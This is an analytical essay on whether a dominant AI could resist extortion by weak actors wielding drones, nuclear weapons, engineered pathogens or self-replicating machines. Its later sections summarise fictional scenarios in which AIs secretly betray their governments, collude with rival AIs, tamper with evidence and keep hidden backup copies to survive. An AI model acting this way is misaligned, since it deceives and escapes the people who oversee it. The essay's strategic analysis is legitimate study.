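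Slow targets help for a similar reason. A defender with time to check whether a shot worked fires again only after a miss. If P = 0.8, it uses 1.25 interceptors per target on average, instead of the six it would use if it had to fire them all at once. An interceptor that succeeds only 68 percent of the time can still provide a good defense if there is time for several attempts.

A few thousand defensive drones might fill the sky over one power station, but a dominant AI would have many stations to protect. Defending the border instead would not solve the problem, because attackers can launch from inside the territory. Ukraine did this when it smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields there.

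Most drone attacks do limited damage. If 5 percent of attacks get through, threatening one that would do 100 units of damage gives the weak actor almost no leverage, but that rate would be far too high for nuclear missiles.

### Smuggled warheads

A good missile shield gives an attacker a reason to avoid missiles. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that even a perfect shield would leave states other ways to deliver nuclear weapons, such as using underwater vehicles or smuggling small devices into enemy territory in advance.

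The defender's main difficulty with a smuggled warhead is finding it. Unlike a missile, the warhead doesn't produce a hot exhaust plume that satellites can see. It emits some radiation, but a detector ten meters away receives only about a hundredth of what it would at one meter, and soil, buildings and ordinary cargo also emit radiation. Sensors therefore have to be close to whatever they check.

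Suppose that 10 million shipping containers enter a country each year and that a scanner wrongly flags one harmless container in 1,000. Inspectors would have to open 10,000 harmless containers a year, or about 27 a day, even though there would probably be no warhead to find. A dominant AI with enough robots could easily do this and could also reduce the number of false alarms. Covering every other way in, including small boats, private aircraft and remote stretches of border, would be harder.

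The defender gets several chances to stop a smuggled weapon, and the shares of attempts that get past each layer multiply, as with Lohn's layers. If guards at the source stop 90 percent of attempts, border checks stop 90 percent of the rest, and searches inside the country stop half of what remains, one attempt in 200 succeeds. Suppose losing a city is a loss of 1,000, between the two losses in the earlier examples. With the usual 50 percent chance that the attacker follows through, and a loss of 2 from encouraging others by giving in, the defender should refuse a demand for 3 whenever fewer than 1 percent of attempts would succeed, so these three imperfect layers would be enough.

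The best place to intervene is at the source of the nuclear material. A warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a large industrial plant. Groups without a state behind them would have to steal the material or receive it from someone, however much an AI taught them about bombs. A dominant AI could watch the plants and stockpiles much more easily than every laboratory that handles DNA.

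The defender would have less success with warheads hidden before it became dominant. Border checks would not find one already inside a city, and a search might lead its owner to set it off. However, almost any proof that the bomb exists would help the defender locate it, and an owner who makes a demand gives up the anonymity that smuggling offers.

It is unclear how much AI would change this search. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026), a RAND paper based on five expert workshops, argues that AI can improve detection but can also help states and other groups obtain more sophisticated weapons. The paper proposes research questions and does not predict which side will gain more.

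### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear state

A dominant AI might instead find a weak state's warheads and destroy them before launch. *Superintelligence Strategy* includes this among the breakthroughs that could give one country a "strategic monopoly" on power. Its examples are sensors that make the ocean transparent, so submarines cannot hide, and AI that locates every mobile missile launcher. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar point and adds that autonomous weapons might knock out a country's nuclear command systems.

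Pimpale argues that cost has protected nuclear arsenals more than physical limits have. To disarm a rival, an attacker must destroy its silos, find its submarines and mobile launchers, prevent a launch on warning, and shoot down any surviving missiles, all at nearly the same time. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites that watch every ocean, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. If interceptors cost $100,000 each while missiles still cost $1 million, the cost-exchange ratio would favor the defender by 10 to 1.

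The example assumes that an interceptor's price falls 100-fold, from $10 million to $100,000. The forecast is for a tenfold fall, which would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile. A defender who needed six interceptors per missile would then still pay six times as much as the attacker. Pimpale's evidence comes from two rocket companies that spend about half to 70 percent of their money on research, engineering and administration. If AI did all of that for free and nothing else changed, total costs would fall two- or threefold. The rest of the tenfold fall would have to come from cheaper parts and production. Pimpale thinks this is realistic, because engineering and testing account for most of the price of many parts.

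Cost would matter less to a dominant AI than to a country with a modest lead, so the harder question is whether the AI could find every weapon. In the same 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubted that it could. Submarines move quietly through tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be a disaster. An attacker could never rehearse the whole strike, so it would have to risk its cities on an untested claim that it had found every weapon.

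Hiding launchers is also cheap. Lalwani described states covering roads with netting and building decoy launchers, and Winter-Levy noted that they could drive the real ones faster. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. The RAND researcher Edward Geist has argued that some of these search problems may be computationally too hard even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy was not sure about going that far.

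Most of this debate is about Russia and China, and a weak actor would be easier to disarm. If a search has a 99 percent chance of finding each launcher, independently of the others, it finds all 10 launchers in a small arsenal 90 percent of the time, but all 200 in a larger one only 13 percent of the time. Missile defense could then intercept missiles from a launcher that the search missed. Even if there were a 1 percent chance that a shared flaw made every interceptor fail, the chance that any missile got through would be about 0.1 percent, the break-even leak rate for the larger threat. This calculation is weak because it again assumes independence, and one unknown tunnel could hide several launchers.

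Destroying only part of an arsenal may also be worthwhile. According to Winter-Levy, many academics hold that destroying 90 percent of a rival's weapons means little if the rest can still devastate you, while American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. The condition for conceding supports the policy view as long as losses add up city by city. At a leak rate of 10 percent, reducing the possible loss from 10,000 to 1,000 lowers the weak actor's leverage from 498 to 48.

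North Korea has so far resisted pressure on the issues it cares about most, although the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output, as Winter-Levy pointed out. A dominant AI might have a much larger advantage in finding weapons, and it could gain that advantage without warning by learning to extract more from the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collected. By contrast, a new network of ocean sensors or a missile shield would be visible for years, giving weak states time to respond.

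Both sides of the debate expect states that feel threatened to take more risks. These states may decide faster, rely more on launching at the first warning, or let junior officers order a launch. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system designed to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. In Powell's model, a regime fighting for its survival is the least likely to back down, which is another reason for caution. A weak state that expected to lose its missiles would also have more reason to smuggle a few warheads abroad first.

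## Weapons not yet invented

The defenses against germs, missiles and nuclear bombs all rely on known facts about the weapon, such as the heat of a rocket engine. If nobody has invented the weapon yet, the defender can only ask whether new technology tends to favor attackers or defenders.

### Bostrom's urn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

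Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to build. A bomb turned out to need material that only large industrial plants can make. Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass would have been enough. In that world, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because persuading other physicists to stop publishing would have meant telling them why. Governments could not have removed all the world's glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

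The *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization first moves far enough away from what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

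- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from secretly preparing serious crimes.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve shared problems when their vital security is at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

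Of the vulnerabilities Bostrom describes, Type-1 is the closest to the threat from a weak actor. It exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can qualify even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a germ in that time that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

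A dominant AI would remove most of the second feature, weak global governance, because it would not need rival governments to agree. Removing the first, weak preventive policing, would mean watching everyone. Bostrom describes a system in which each person wears a device with cameras and microphones, and estimates that at $140 per person per year it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The essay *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that state surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient against a Type-1 vulnerability. Without such surveillance, the AI would still have to block attacks by the apocalyptic residual.

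Blocking some attacks may help less than one would expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people in the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how destructive the technology would be. The same reasoning applies to a shield that stops some of the attacks. Suppose that 1,000 people attack with a new weapon, and that each attack would kill the same unknown number of people, anywhere from a million to everyone alive, with every tenfold step equally likely. If devastation means about 1.2 billion deaths, its chance is about 98 percent with no defense. A shield that stops half the attacks lowers it to 90 percent, and one that stops 99 in 100 lowers it to 47 percent.

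### Recipes for ruin

The physicist Michael Nielsen defines *recipes for ruin* in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) as simple instructions that could end humanity or cause a worldwide catastrophe, and that governments could hardly control. Nobody knows whether any exist that need only cheap, common materials.

Nielsen's best illustration is an imaginary planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and deserts of magnesium sand, whose grains have a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so somebody who made a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they knew a good deal of chemistry, and then anyone could do it.

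Nielsen thinks the absence of such a disaster in Earth's history is some evidence that one would be hard to cause, but that a deliberate search could find what chance has missed. Even in billions of years, natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of molecules. Someone who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones.

In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) prefers to ask how vulnerable the world is, since the answer changes over time. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen argues that bioengineering now plausibly allows much smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction. He thinks it very likely that a superintelligence would discover recipes for ruin, and notes that humans found the known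 threats while searching slowly. He admits that people with different training have very different intuitions about this, and that a few examples rarely change them.

An extortionist would have difficulty using a recipe that anyone could follow, because proving that it works might reveal it to the defender and to every potential imitator. Even announcing that the recipe exists could be dangerous, because other people would then know there was something to look for.

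### Why attackers might keep the advantage

Destroying something usually takes less precision than building it. A living body works only if its parts are arranged in one of relatively few ways, and almost any large change kills it. The energy needed for destruction can also be cheap. Nielsen calculates that the energy in a one-kiloton explosion would cost roughly $50,000 as electricity, so the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, about 15 kilotons, would cost $750,000. Nuclear weapons are expensive because of their materials and engineering, so a dominant AI cannot assume that an attacker using some other technology would need much energy or money to destroy a city.

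People and ecosystems are also fragile in ways that a defender cannot quickly change. Humans need breathable air, food and a narrow range of body temperature. A dominant AI that cared about people would have to protect them as well as itself. It could keep copies of itself in bunkers, or perhaps in space, but it could not make several billion people equally hard to kill.

The attacker also chooses the time and the method, so preparing for 50 kinds of attack may not help against a 51st. Faster technology can make this worse. One reader of Tabarrok's essay on the offense-defense balance, discussed below, pointed out that speeding up attack and defense equally favors neither side unless part of the defense takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose an attack takes 30 days to do its damage, and people need 7 days to agree on a response and carry it out. If technology makes everything except the people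 ten times faster, the attack takes 3 days and the response still takes 7.

In the worst case, no defense is physically possible, and Bostrom calls such a world permanently vulnerable. The exposure window then never closes, and even a much longer capability lag would only delay its opening.

### Why defenders might gain it

A dominant AI could look for dangerous inventions before weak actors do. Suppose there are 20 recipes for ruin, and the AI has a 99 percent chance of finding each one, while all the weak actors together have a 10 percent chance. If the searches are independent, the chance that weak actors find at least one that the AI has missed is about 2 percent. As with software flaws, the figure would be lower if both sides tended to find the same recipes.

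Finding a recipe would not be enough if the AI could not stop others from using it. But the AI would at least know which materials to guard, and it could influence the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection comes first. Today this depends on persuading many competing laboratories and governments, so it would be easier for a dominant AI. However, Bostrom warns that changing the order does not solve the problem if attack still has the advantage over defense once both sides have the best possible technology.

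Searching for undiscovered weapons has its own dangers. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not react. A superintelligence should make fewer such mistakes, but it would be investigating less familiar things. It could cause the disaster it was trying to prevent, or write down instructions that someone later stole.

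The defender's other large advantage is its control of matter, energy and sensors. Whether a recipe works depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of physics. Nielsen's example is a disease, which can cause a pandemic only if people's immune systems are not ready for it. A defender with enough resources can change these conditions in advance by vaccinating people, hardening buildings or replacing a vulnerable crop.

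Fire shows that a society can defend itself against a weapon that nearly everyone has. Anyone can buy matches, and nobody tries to make matches that can't burn buildings. Instead, societies use safer materials, alarms, building codes and fire brigades. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014, or nearly 2 percent of its economic output. Fires still destroy buildings every day, which a society can tolerate because one fire rarely spreads to a whole city. People also had centuries to learn from their failures, whereas a defender facing a recipe for ruin might not survive the first failure.

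### The historical record

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that people who expect new technology to upset the balance have to explain why it has so seldom done so. His main evidence is a graph of war deaths per head of the world's population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, although soldiers went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

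Tabarrok also draws evidence from computers and biology. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker must protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacking easier therefore helps each side when it attacks and hurts it when it defends, so the balance of power may barely change.

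Defenders also adapt, which tends to restore the balance after a shock. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy that owned it would buy any effective protection that cost less than the carrier. A larger threat justifies more spending on defense. This assumes that somebody can make the protection and install it in time. An extortionist needs the advantage only until the defender pays, and the return to equilibrium can be slow. Another reader of Tabarrok's essay gave the example of the Mongols, who kept an advantage from better logistics for about 60 years.

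Several readers objected to using war deaths as a measure. One of them, Ben Stewart, argued that deaths depend on many other things, including how governments react to new weapons. Castles favored defenders until cannons could break them, and machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders a large advantage in the First World War, which still killed millions of people. Another reader suggested that better medicine may also have offset deadlier weapons.

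The graph also leaves out weapons that nobody has wanted to use. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out in a reply that countries could probably have built nuclear weapons far more destructive than any they built. They had no use for weapons that would ruin land they expected to live on. Fewer than ten countries have faced that choice, so their restraint is weak evidence about what thousands of groups would do.

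A clean record is weak evidence about rare disasters. If every century since 1400 had carried a 10 percent chance of a black ball, humanity would still have had a 53 percent chance of getting through six centuries without one. We could also only have observed a clean record, since nobody would be studying the graph if humanity had not survived.

Tabarrok's explanation fits some weak actors much better than others. A small state that threatens a dominant AI has territory, leaders and an economy to protect, so the same technology that helps it attack may also expose it. But Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that someone who wants to destroy the world with an engineered disease isn't also a defender. David Manheim, another reader, concluded that if Tabarrok is right about the past, people should worry more about biological weapons. Stewart also thought that cheap weapons with expensive countermeasures,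 such as terrorists' homemade bombs, could matter a lot for violence by small groups even if wars between states stayed much the same.

### How fast self-replicating machines could consume the biosphere

Physics can sometimes limit a weapon that nobody has built. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned about microscopic machines that copy themselves and might turn all living things into more machines, a scenario that became known as gray goo. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how quickly this could happen. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.)

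Freitas estimated that the smallest workable self-replicating machine would contain about 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. Life on Earth weighs about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, nearly a quarter of it carbon. One machine and its copies would use up all that carbon after about 109 doublings, or three hours.

Travel time would slow the spread of self-replicating machines. If they drifted on the wind at 10 meters a second, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from one starting point, but only about 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced ones. Shortages of some elements could also slow copying. Collecting enough sulfur for the designs that Freitas examined might make it up to 41 times slower, although other designs might need less sulfur.

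Waste heat sets a firmer limit. Building each kilogram of machines releases energy, and the Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more of it into space. The shortest time in which the machines can finish the job without pushing the average surface temperature above T is

t = E / (kT⁴ − S)

E is the heat released in the last round of copying, S is the sunlight that the Earth absorbs, and kT⁴ is the heat that it radiates at temperature T. Freitas used S = 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts and k = 2.8 × 10⁷, with T in kelvins. In this simple model, which leaves out greenhouse gases, the Earth radiates as much as it absorbs at 281 kelvins. When it is four degrees warmer, it radiates about 10¹⁶ watts more than it absorbs, which is several hundred times humanity's total energy use. If building machines releases 100 megajoules per kilogram, E is about 5 × 10²³ joules. Dividing that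 by 10¹⁶ watts gives 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounded to 20.

| Warming allowed | 100 MJ per kg | 10 MJ per kg | 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that self-replicating machines would either copy themselves slowly or give off a lot of heat, and that vigilant monitoring would detect them early in either case. He recommended continuous infrared observation of the Earth's surface by satellite, and direct sampling on land, at sea and in the air to find machines that copied themselves too slowly for satellites to detect their heat.

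In *Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), the computer scientist Hal Finney praised Freitas's calculations but not his conclusion. The estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram is for processes that nobody has designed to save energy. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would design them to use less, and plants already need only 38. In one of Freitas's scenarios, the last stage of growth takes seven months, but Finney calculated that it would take about three weeks at 10 megajoules per kilogram. Drexler thought that 0.1 might be possible in theory, though Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it.

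Finney also objected that detecting the machines would not necessarily stop them. Freitas had given three reasons to expect defenders to do well while the machines were still multiplying. Defenders can build up forces in advance, they can concentrate on attacking while the machines must also copy themselves, and breaking a complicated machine is easier than making one. The last point usually favors offense, but here it favors defenders because the attacker must keep the machines working. If a defending robot needs 10 seconds to disable a machine that takes 100 seconds to copy itself, a defending force with a tenth of the machines' mass can hold their numbers steady. But Freitas thought a deliberate attacker would let the machines multiply quietly and then switch them to pure destruction. After that, only the advantage of preparing in advance would fully remain.

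Freitas imagined full protection as about 10²¹ microscopic robots that would inspect every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney replied that this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that attackers could destroy the world ten times over before anyone built such a system. He also found it odd to pit such advanced defenders against machines less efficient than grass.

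That mismatch is much more plausible for a dominant AI, which would by definition be far ahead of its attackers. It would still need the robots in place first. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Freitas and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, says that effective countermeasures are feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

The machines' heat would be a useful warning, but it might not leave much time to respond. If copying releases 100 megajoules per kilogram and each copy takes 100 seconds, a ton of machines gives off a gigawatt, about the output of a large power station. With enough material within reach, the machines could grow from one ton to 50 million tons in about 43 minutes. In Freitas's seven-month scenario, the heat limit begins to slow them down only around that point.

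The limit also applies only to machines that consume a large part of the biosphere. All living people together weigh about 4 × 10¹¹ kilograms, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the biosphere's mass. Even at 100 megajoules per kilogram, machines that consumed only human bodies would release about 4 × 10¹⁹ joules, which is about as much energy as the Earth absorbs from sunlight in four minutes.

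## Threats that defenses do not cover

What a dominant AI has to defend depends on its values, or on those of the people who command it. For example, a weapon that killed everyone on Earth but left the machines running would destroy almost everything that matters to an AI that cares mainly about people, but almost nothing that matters to an AI that cares only about the machines. Some threats are also against places where the AI has no defenses, and others are false.

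### What the defender cares about

The table compares an AI that protects people with one that values only its own continuation.

| What an attacker might harm | AI that protects people | AI that values only its own continuation |
|---|---|---|
| People's bodies | Must protect about 8 billion | Needs only the workers it still depends on |
| Food, water and air | Must keep them safe for everyone | Needs cooling water, and supplies for any workers |
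| Data centers | Must protect them, because it runs on them | Must protect them |
| Electricity | Must supply hospitals and homes as well as machines | Must supply its own machines |
| Chip and robot factories | Needs them to build defenses | Needs them to replace worn-out parts |
| Forests and wild animals | Must protect them if people need or value them | Can let them die |

A self-interested AI has no direct reason to give in to a pandemic threat. It has an indirect reason as long as people run its power stations and mines, but that reason weakens as robots replace them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI of roughly this kind, a fictional Chinese superintelligence called DeepCent-2. It wants power, computing capacity and certain kinds of information, and it considers the Chinese population an annoying impediment, so nobody could extort it by threatening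 to release a plague in China.

The self-interested AI can also hide copies of itself, whereas people have no backups. If there are 100 copies and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, the attacker destroys them all only about once in 38,000 attempts. An indifferent AI is still not preferable, because people would then have no defender at all.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that shows how much a defender might give up because of its values. An American AI called Elara-3 shares its country's values. Two weaker AIs, Agent-4 and Deep-2, do not care about people and have built up biological and conventional weapons. They offer to leave Earth alone in exchange for most of the rest of the universe, and Elara-3 agrees to let them have 75 percent of it.

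The weaker AIs would probably have lost a war. A few weeks before the offer, they put their own chance of taking over at 10 percent. If Elara-3 had a 90 percent chance of keeping everything and cared only about its average share, it would have refused any offer below 90 percent. It accepted 25 percent, so avoiding the war must have been worth at least 65 percent of the universe to it. In the scenario, Elara-3 accepts because it hates the death and destruction that a war would cause and would rather have a small certain share than risk losing everything.

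This is a story, and its author chose the numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo commented that the United States might simply have kept racing and won everything. But the direction of the effect is plausible. Unlike its opponents, Elara-3 also has to ask people for permission before it breaks laws or norms.

### Threats against things the attacker already holds

A defense that blocks attacks has to be between the attacker and the target. In 1990, Iraq occupied Kuwait and threatened to destroy Kuwaiti oil fields if anyone used force to remove its troops. An American-led coalition attacked anyway, and Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells as they retreated. Air defenses could not have saved the wells, because the Iraqi troops were already there.

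A regime can threaten its own citizens, or a group can threaten hostages it has hidden. An attacker might also threaten something irreplaceable in its own territory, such as the last habitat of a species. The leak rate for all these threats is effectively 100 percent, so whether to concede depends only on how likely the attacker is to follow through, how bad the harm would be, and how much the defender would lose by giving in.

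A dominant AI could reduce the harm in some cases. For example, if it had already stored seeds and genetic samples, burning a forest would cause less permanent loss. It can't make the deaths of hostages less permanent in this way.

One version of the threat involves suffering inside computers. *S-risks* are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale. DiGiovanni argues in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that AIs in conflict might deliberately create something terrible as a tactic, even if none of them wants it for its own sake. The Center for Reducing Suffering similarly considers it conceivable that agents in an escalating war would threaten worst-case outcomes to make the other side yield.

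An attacker might create conscious digital minds and make them suffer. *Detecting Qualia in Natural and Artificial Agents* (2017) raises the possibility of "ransomware with conscious artificial hostages". *Superintelligence 12*, a discussion of a chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists blackmail as one reason an AI might simulate beings that matter morally. The attacker would need no access to anything the defender owns, only a computer that the defender has not found. The amount of suffering could be very large. A simulated mind running at 75 times human speed, the speed at which leading AIs think in part of *AI 2027*, would experience 75 years in one year.

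Whether a computation can suffer is controversial, as DiGiovanni acknowledges, but the threat can still work on a defender that is uncertain. Suppose a defender thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the simulated minds would be conscious, and that their suffering would then be as bad as a loss of 10,000. Its expected loss if the attacker follows through is 100. With the usual 50 percent chance of that happening, and a loss of 2 from encouraging others, the attacker's leverage is 48. A defender that does not care about the suffering of strangers would lose nothing if the attacker followed through.

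A threat like this may also win the defender fewer allies than a threat to release a disease, which would endanger nearly everyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a general norm against extortion is especially valuable in such cases, because it protects people whose values few others share.

When a threat targets something undefended, the defender can only prevent it or refuse to give in. To prevent it, the defender must keep the attacker from getting the hostages or computers, or find them and take them from the attacker before it acts. A dominant AI could rescue hostages better than any government, and it could control the supply of advanced chips. The AI Futures Project describes a system in which countries register their chips and seal each one in a box with a device that reports the chip's activity. The project expects any such system to miss a few secret data centers.

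A hidden data center with 5 percent of the former computing power may not matter for a treaty that limits AI development, because it can do research only about 5 percent as fast. But an extortionist does not have to keep up with anyone, and could use the same data center to run 5 percent as many suffering minds, which might be an enormous number.

Refusal deters threats because an attacker who knows that the defender will never give in has no reason to spend money on holding hostages or running computers. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a defender that adopts this policy in advance and keeps to it even when it sees strong evidence that a particular threat is real. But a defender who cares about the victims has to let them suffer if the attacker follows through. An attacker can also demonstrate commitment by carrying out part of the threat, such as killing one hostage. Even so,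 refusing can cause less harm overall if giving in would encourage enough other groups to try the same thing.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes a different approach, in which an AI also cares about preventing something harmless, such as an attacker burning its own money, so that attackers can threaten that instead. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues found ways to make language models respond similarly to these harmless threats and to harmful ones.

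### Hoaxes

An attacker who has no weapon can still claim to have one. After the anthrax letters of 2001, American police and laboratories had to respond to thousands of suspicious powders, nearly all harmless. Mailing an envelope of flour costs almost nothing, while responding to it may mean evacuating a building and testing everyone inside.

To allow for bluffs, multiply the expected loss from refusing by b, the probability that the threat is real. With a 50 percent chance of follow-through, a possible loss of 10,000 and a cost of 2 from encouraging others, some concession is worthwhile if

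b × 0.5 × q × 10,000 > 2

where q is the leak rate. Against an undefended target, b only has to exceed 1 in 2,500. With a leak rate of 1 percent, it has to exceed 1 in 25, and with a leak rate of 0.1 percent, it has to exceed 2 in 5. Good defenses therefore protect against bluffs as well as real attacks. Hoaxers will do best with threats that no shield covers, such as a weapon nobody has heard of or a secret computer full of suffering minds.

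Hoaxers also make each other's threats less effective, because a defender who faces more hoaxes has more reason never to pay. The few extortionists who are not bluffing may then have to prove that their weapons work.

Better detection would help a lot. Suppose a defender receives 10,000 threats a year, of which one is real, and its investigators always recognize the real one but mistake 1 hoax in 100 for real. They would raise about 100 false alarms. A superintelligence that made one-hundredth as many mistakes would raise about one. It could check whether the person making the threat had ever bought laboratory equipment, whether their story was physically possible, and whether their messages to friends matched it.

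Detecting a bluff depends on evidence, and a short anonymous message may contain almost none. A hoaxer and a real attacker could send exactly the same words, so even a superintelligent defender could not distinguish them by the message alone. It would have to look elsewhere, and some claims are very hard to disprove. To rule out a secret computer, for example, it would have to search every place where one might be.

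Lie detection would not close this gap. The AI Futures Project notes that today's lie detectors don't work very well, but that advanced AI might produce good ones. Even a perfect lie detector would work only on people the defender could question, and someone who wrongly believed they had a weapon would pass.

The people in charge may not trust the detector. In *AI 2027*, China would not trust a lie detector built by American AIs, and China's own AIs might have sabotaged one built there. In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, Elara-3 correctly becomes confident that Agent-4 is hostile, but Agent-4 has tampered with the evidence, and human scientists find the results ambiguous. A dominant AI would face this problem only if it took orders, because it would then have to convince people who could not check its reasoning.

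### When the defense is the cost

In December 2001 a passenger tried and failed to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight to Miami. American airports later made most passengers take off their shoes, and they kept the rule until 2025. If 800 million passengers a year each lost 30 seconds, the response to the failed attack took up almost 7 million hours of their time a year.

A weak actor can do harm without a successful attack, and sometimes without any attack. In December 2018, reports of drones near Gatwick Airport, south of London, disrupted about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. The police never proved who was responsible. The websites that limited access after the PHP flaws became public were also disrupted, though no attack had reached them.

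Burdens like these can be large even for a dominant AI. If it controls a tenth of the world economy, security measures that reduce its output by 1 percent cost it about $120 billion a year. That is twice the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the yearly cost of the missile shield.

*AI 2027* has an example in which the stronger side imposes the burden. American cyberattacks, and the fear of more, slow Chinese AI research by about 25 percent, partly because the Chinese company has to test its data repeatedly for tampering. The slowdown reaches 40 percent by February 2028. The American company also has to slow down, but by less.

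In the AI Futures Project's later scenario, much of the burden comes from the weaker side's weapons. The treaty that ends the crisis requires countries to shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power for several months, which throws the economy into disarray. The United States also has to carry out mass surveillance, described in the scenario as "stifling, but bearable", to make sure Agent-4 is not making more biological weapons.

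A weak actor can offer to disarm in exchange for payment. If guarding against the actor costs the defender 100 a year, the defender should be willing to pay up to 100 a year for disarmament that the actor can prove. But the defender saves money only if it can then cut back its defenses. If 50 groups could release a dangerous germ, paying one of them to stop saves almost nothing, because the air filters have to keep running for the other 49. A weak actor has more leverage if the defender built a costly defense specifically against it, such as a ring of interceptors around one country.

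A dominant AI can choose defenses that burden people less. Air filters and automatic software updates run all the time, so a threat does not require the defender to do anything new. Border closures and evacuations are much more vulnerable to false threats, because an attacker can trigger them repeatedly with a phone call. Ignoring the calls would avoid the disruption, but one of the threats might be real.

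### The deal in *AI 2027*

In the more hopeful of *AI 2027*'s two endings, a superintelligence called Safer-4 makes a deal with a weaker AI, DeepCent-2. The American company behind Safer-4 slows down to make its AI safe, then uses its greater computing power to regain the lead. By July 2028, Safer-4 is stronger than DeepCent-2. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this ending as a forecast, not a recommendation.

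DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4, admits that it does not care about China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree that Safer-4 will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 will also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more. Neither trusts the other, so they design a new AI to enforce the deal and plan to replace most of the world's AI chips with chips that can run only that AI.

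DeepCent-2 never threatens a catastrophe in this negotiation. Its share reflects the two sides' relative power, and its leverage seems to come from the prospect of war and from its position inside China. In February, Safer-4's predecessor warned the American president that an all-out race might lead to war, possibly nuclear, and that China was already making vague threats. Both countries then built robot armies. China's leaders trust DeepCent-2 and have put it in their military. Selling them out is a trade, since Safer-4 gains something it did not have before.

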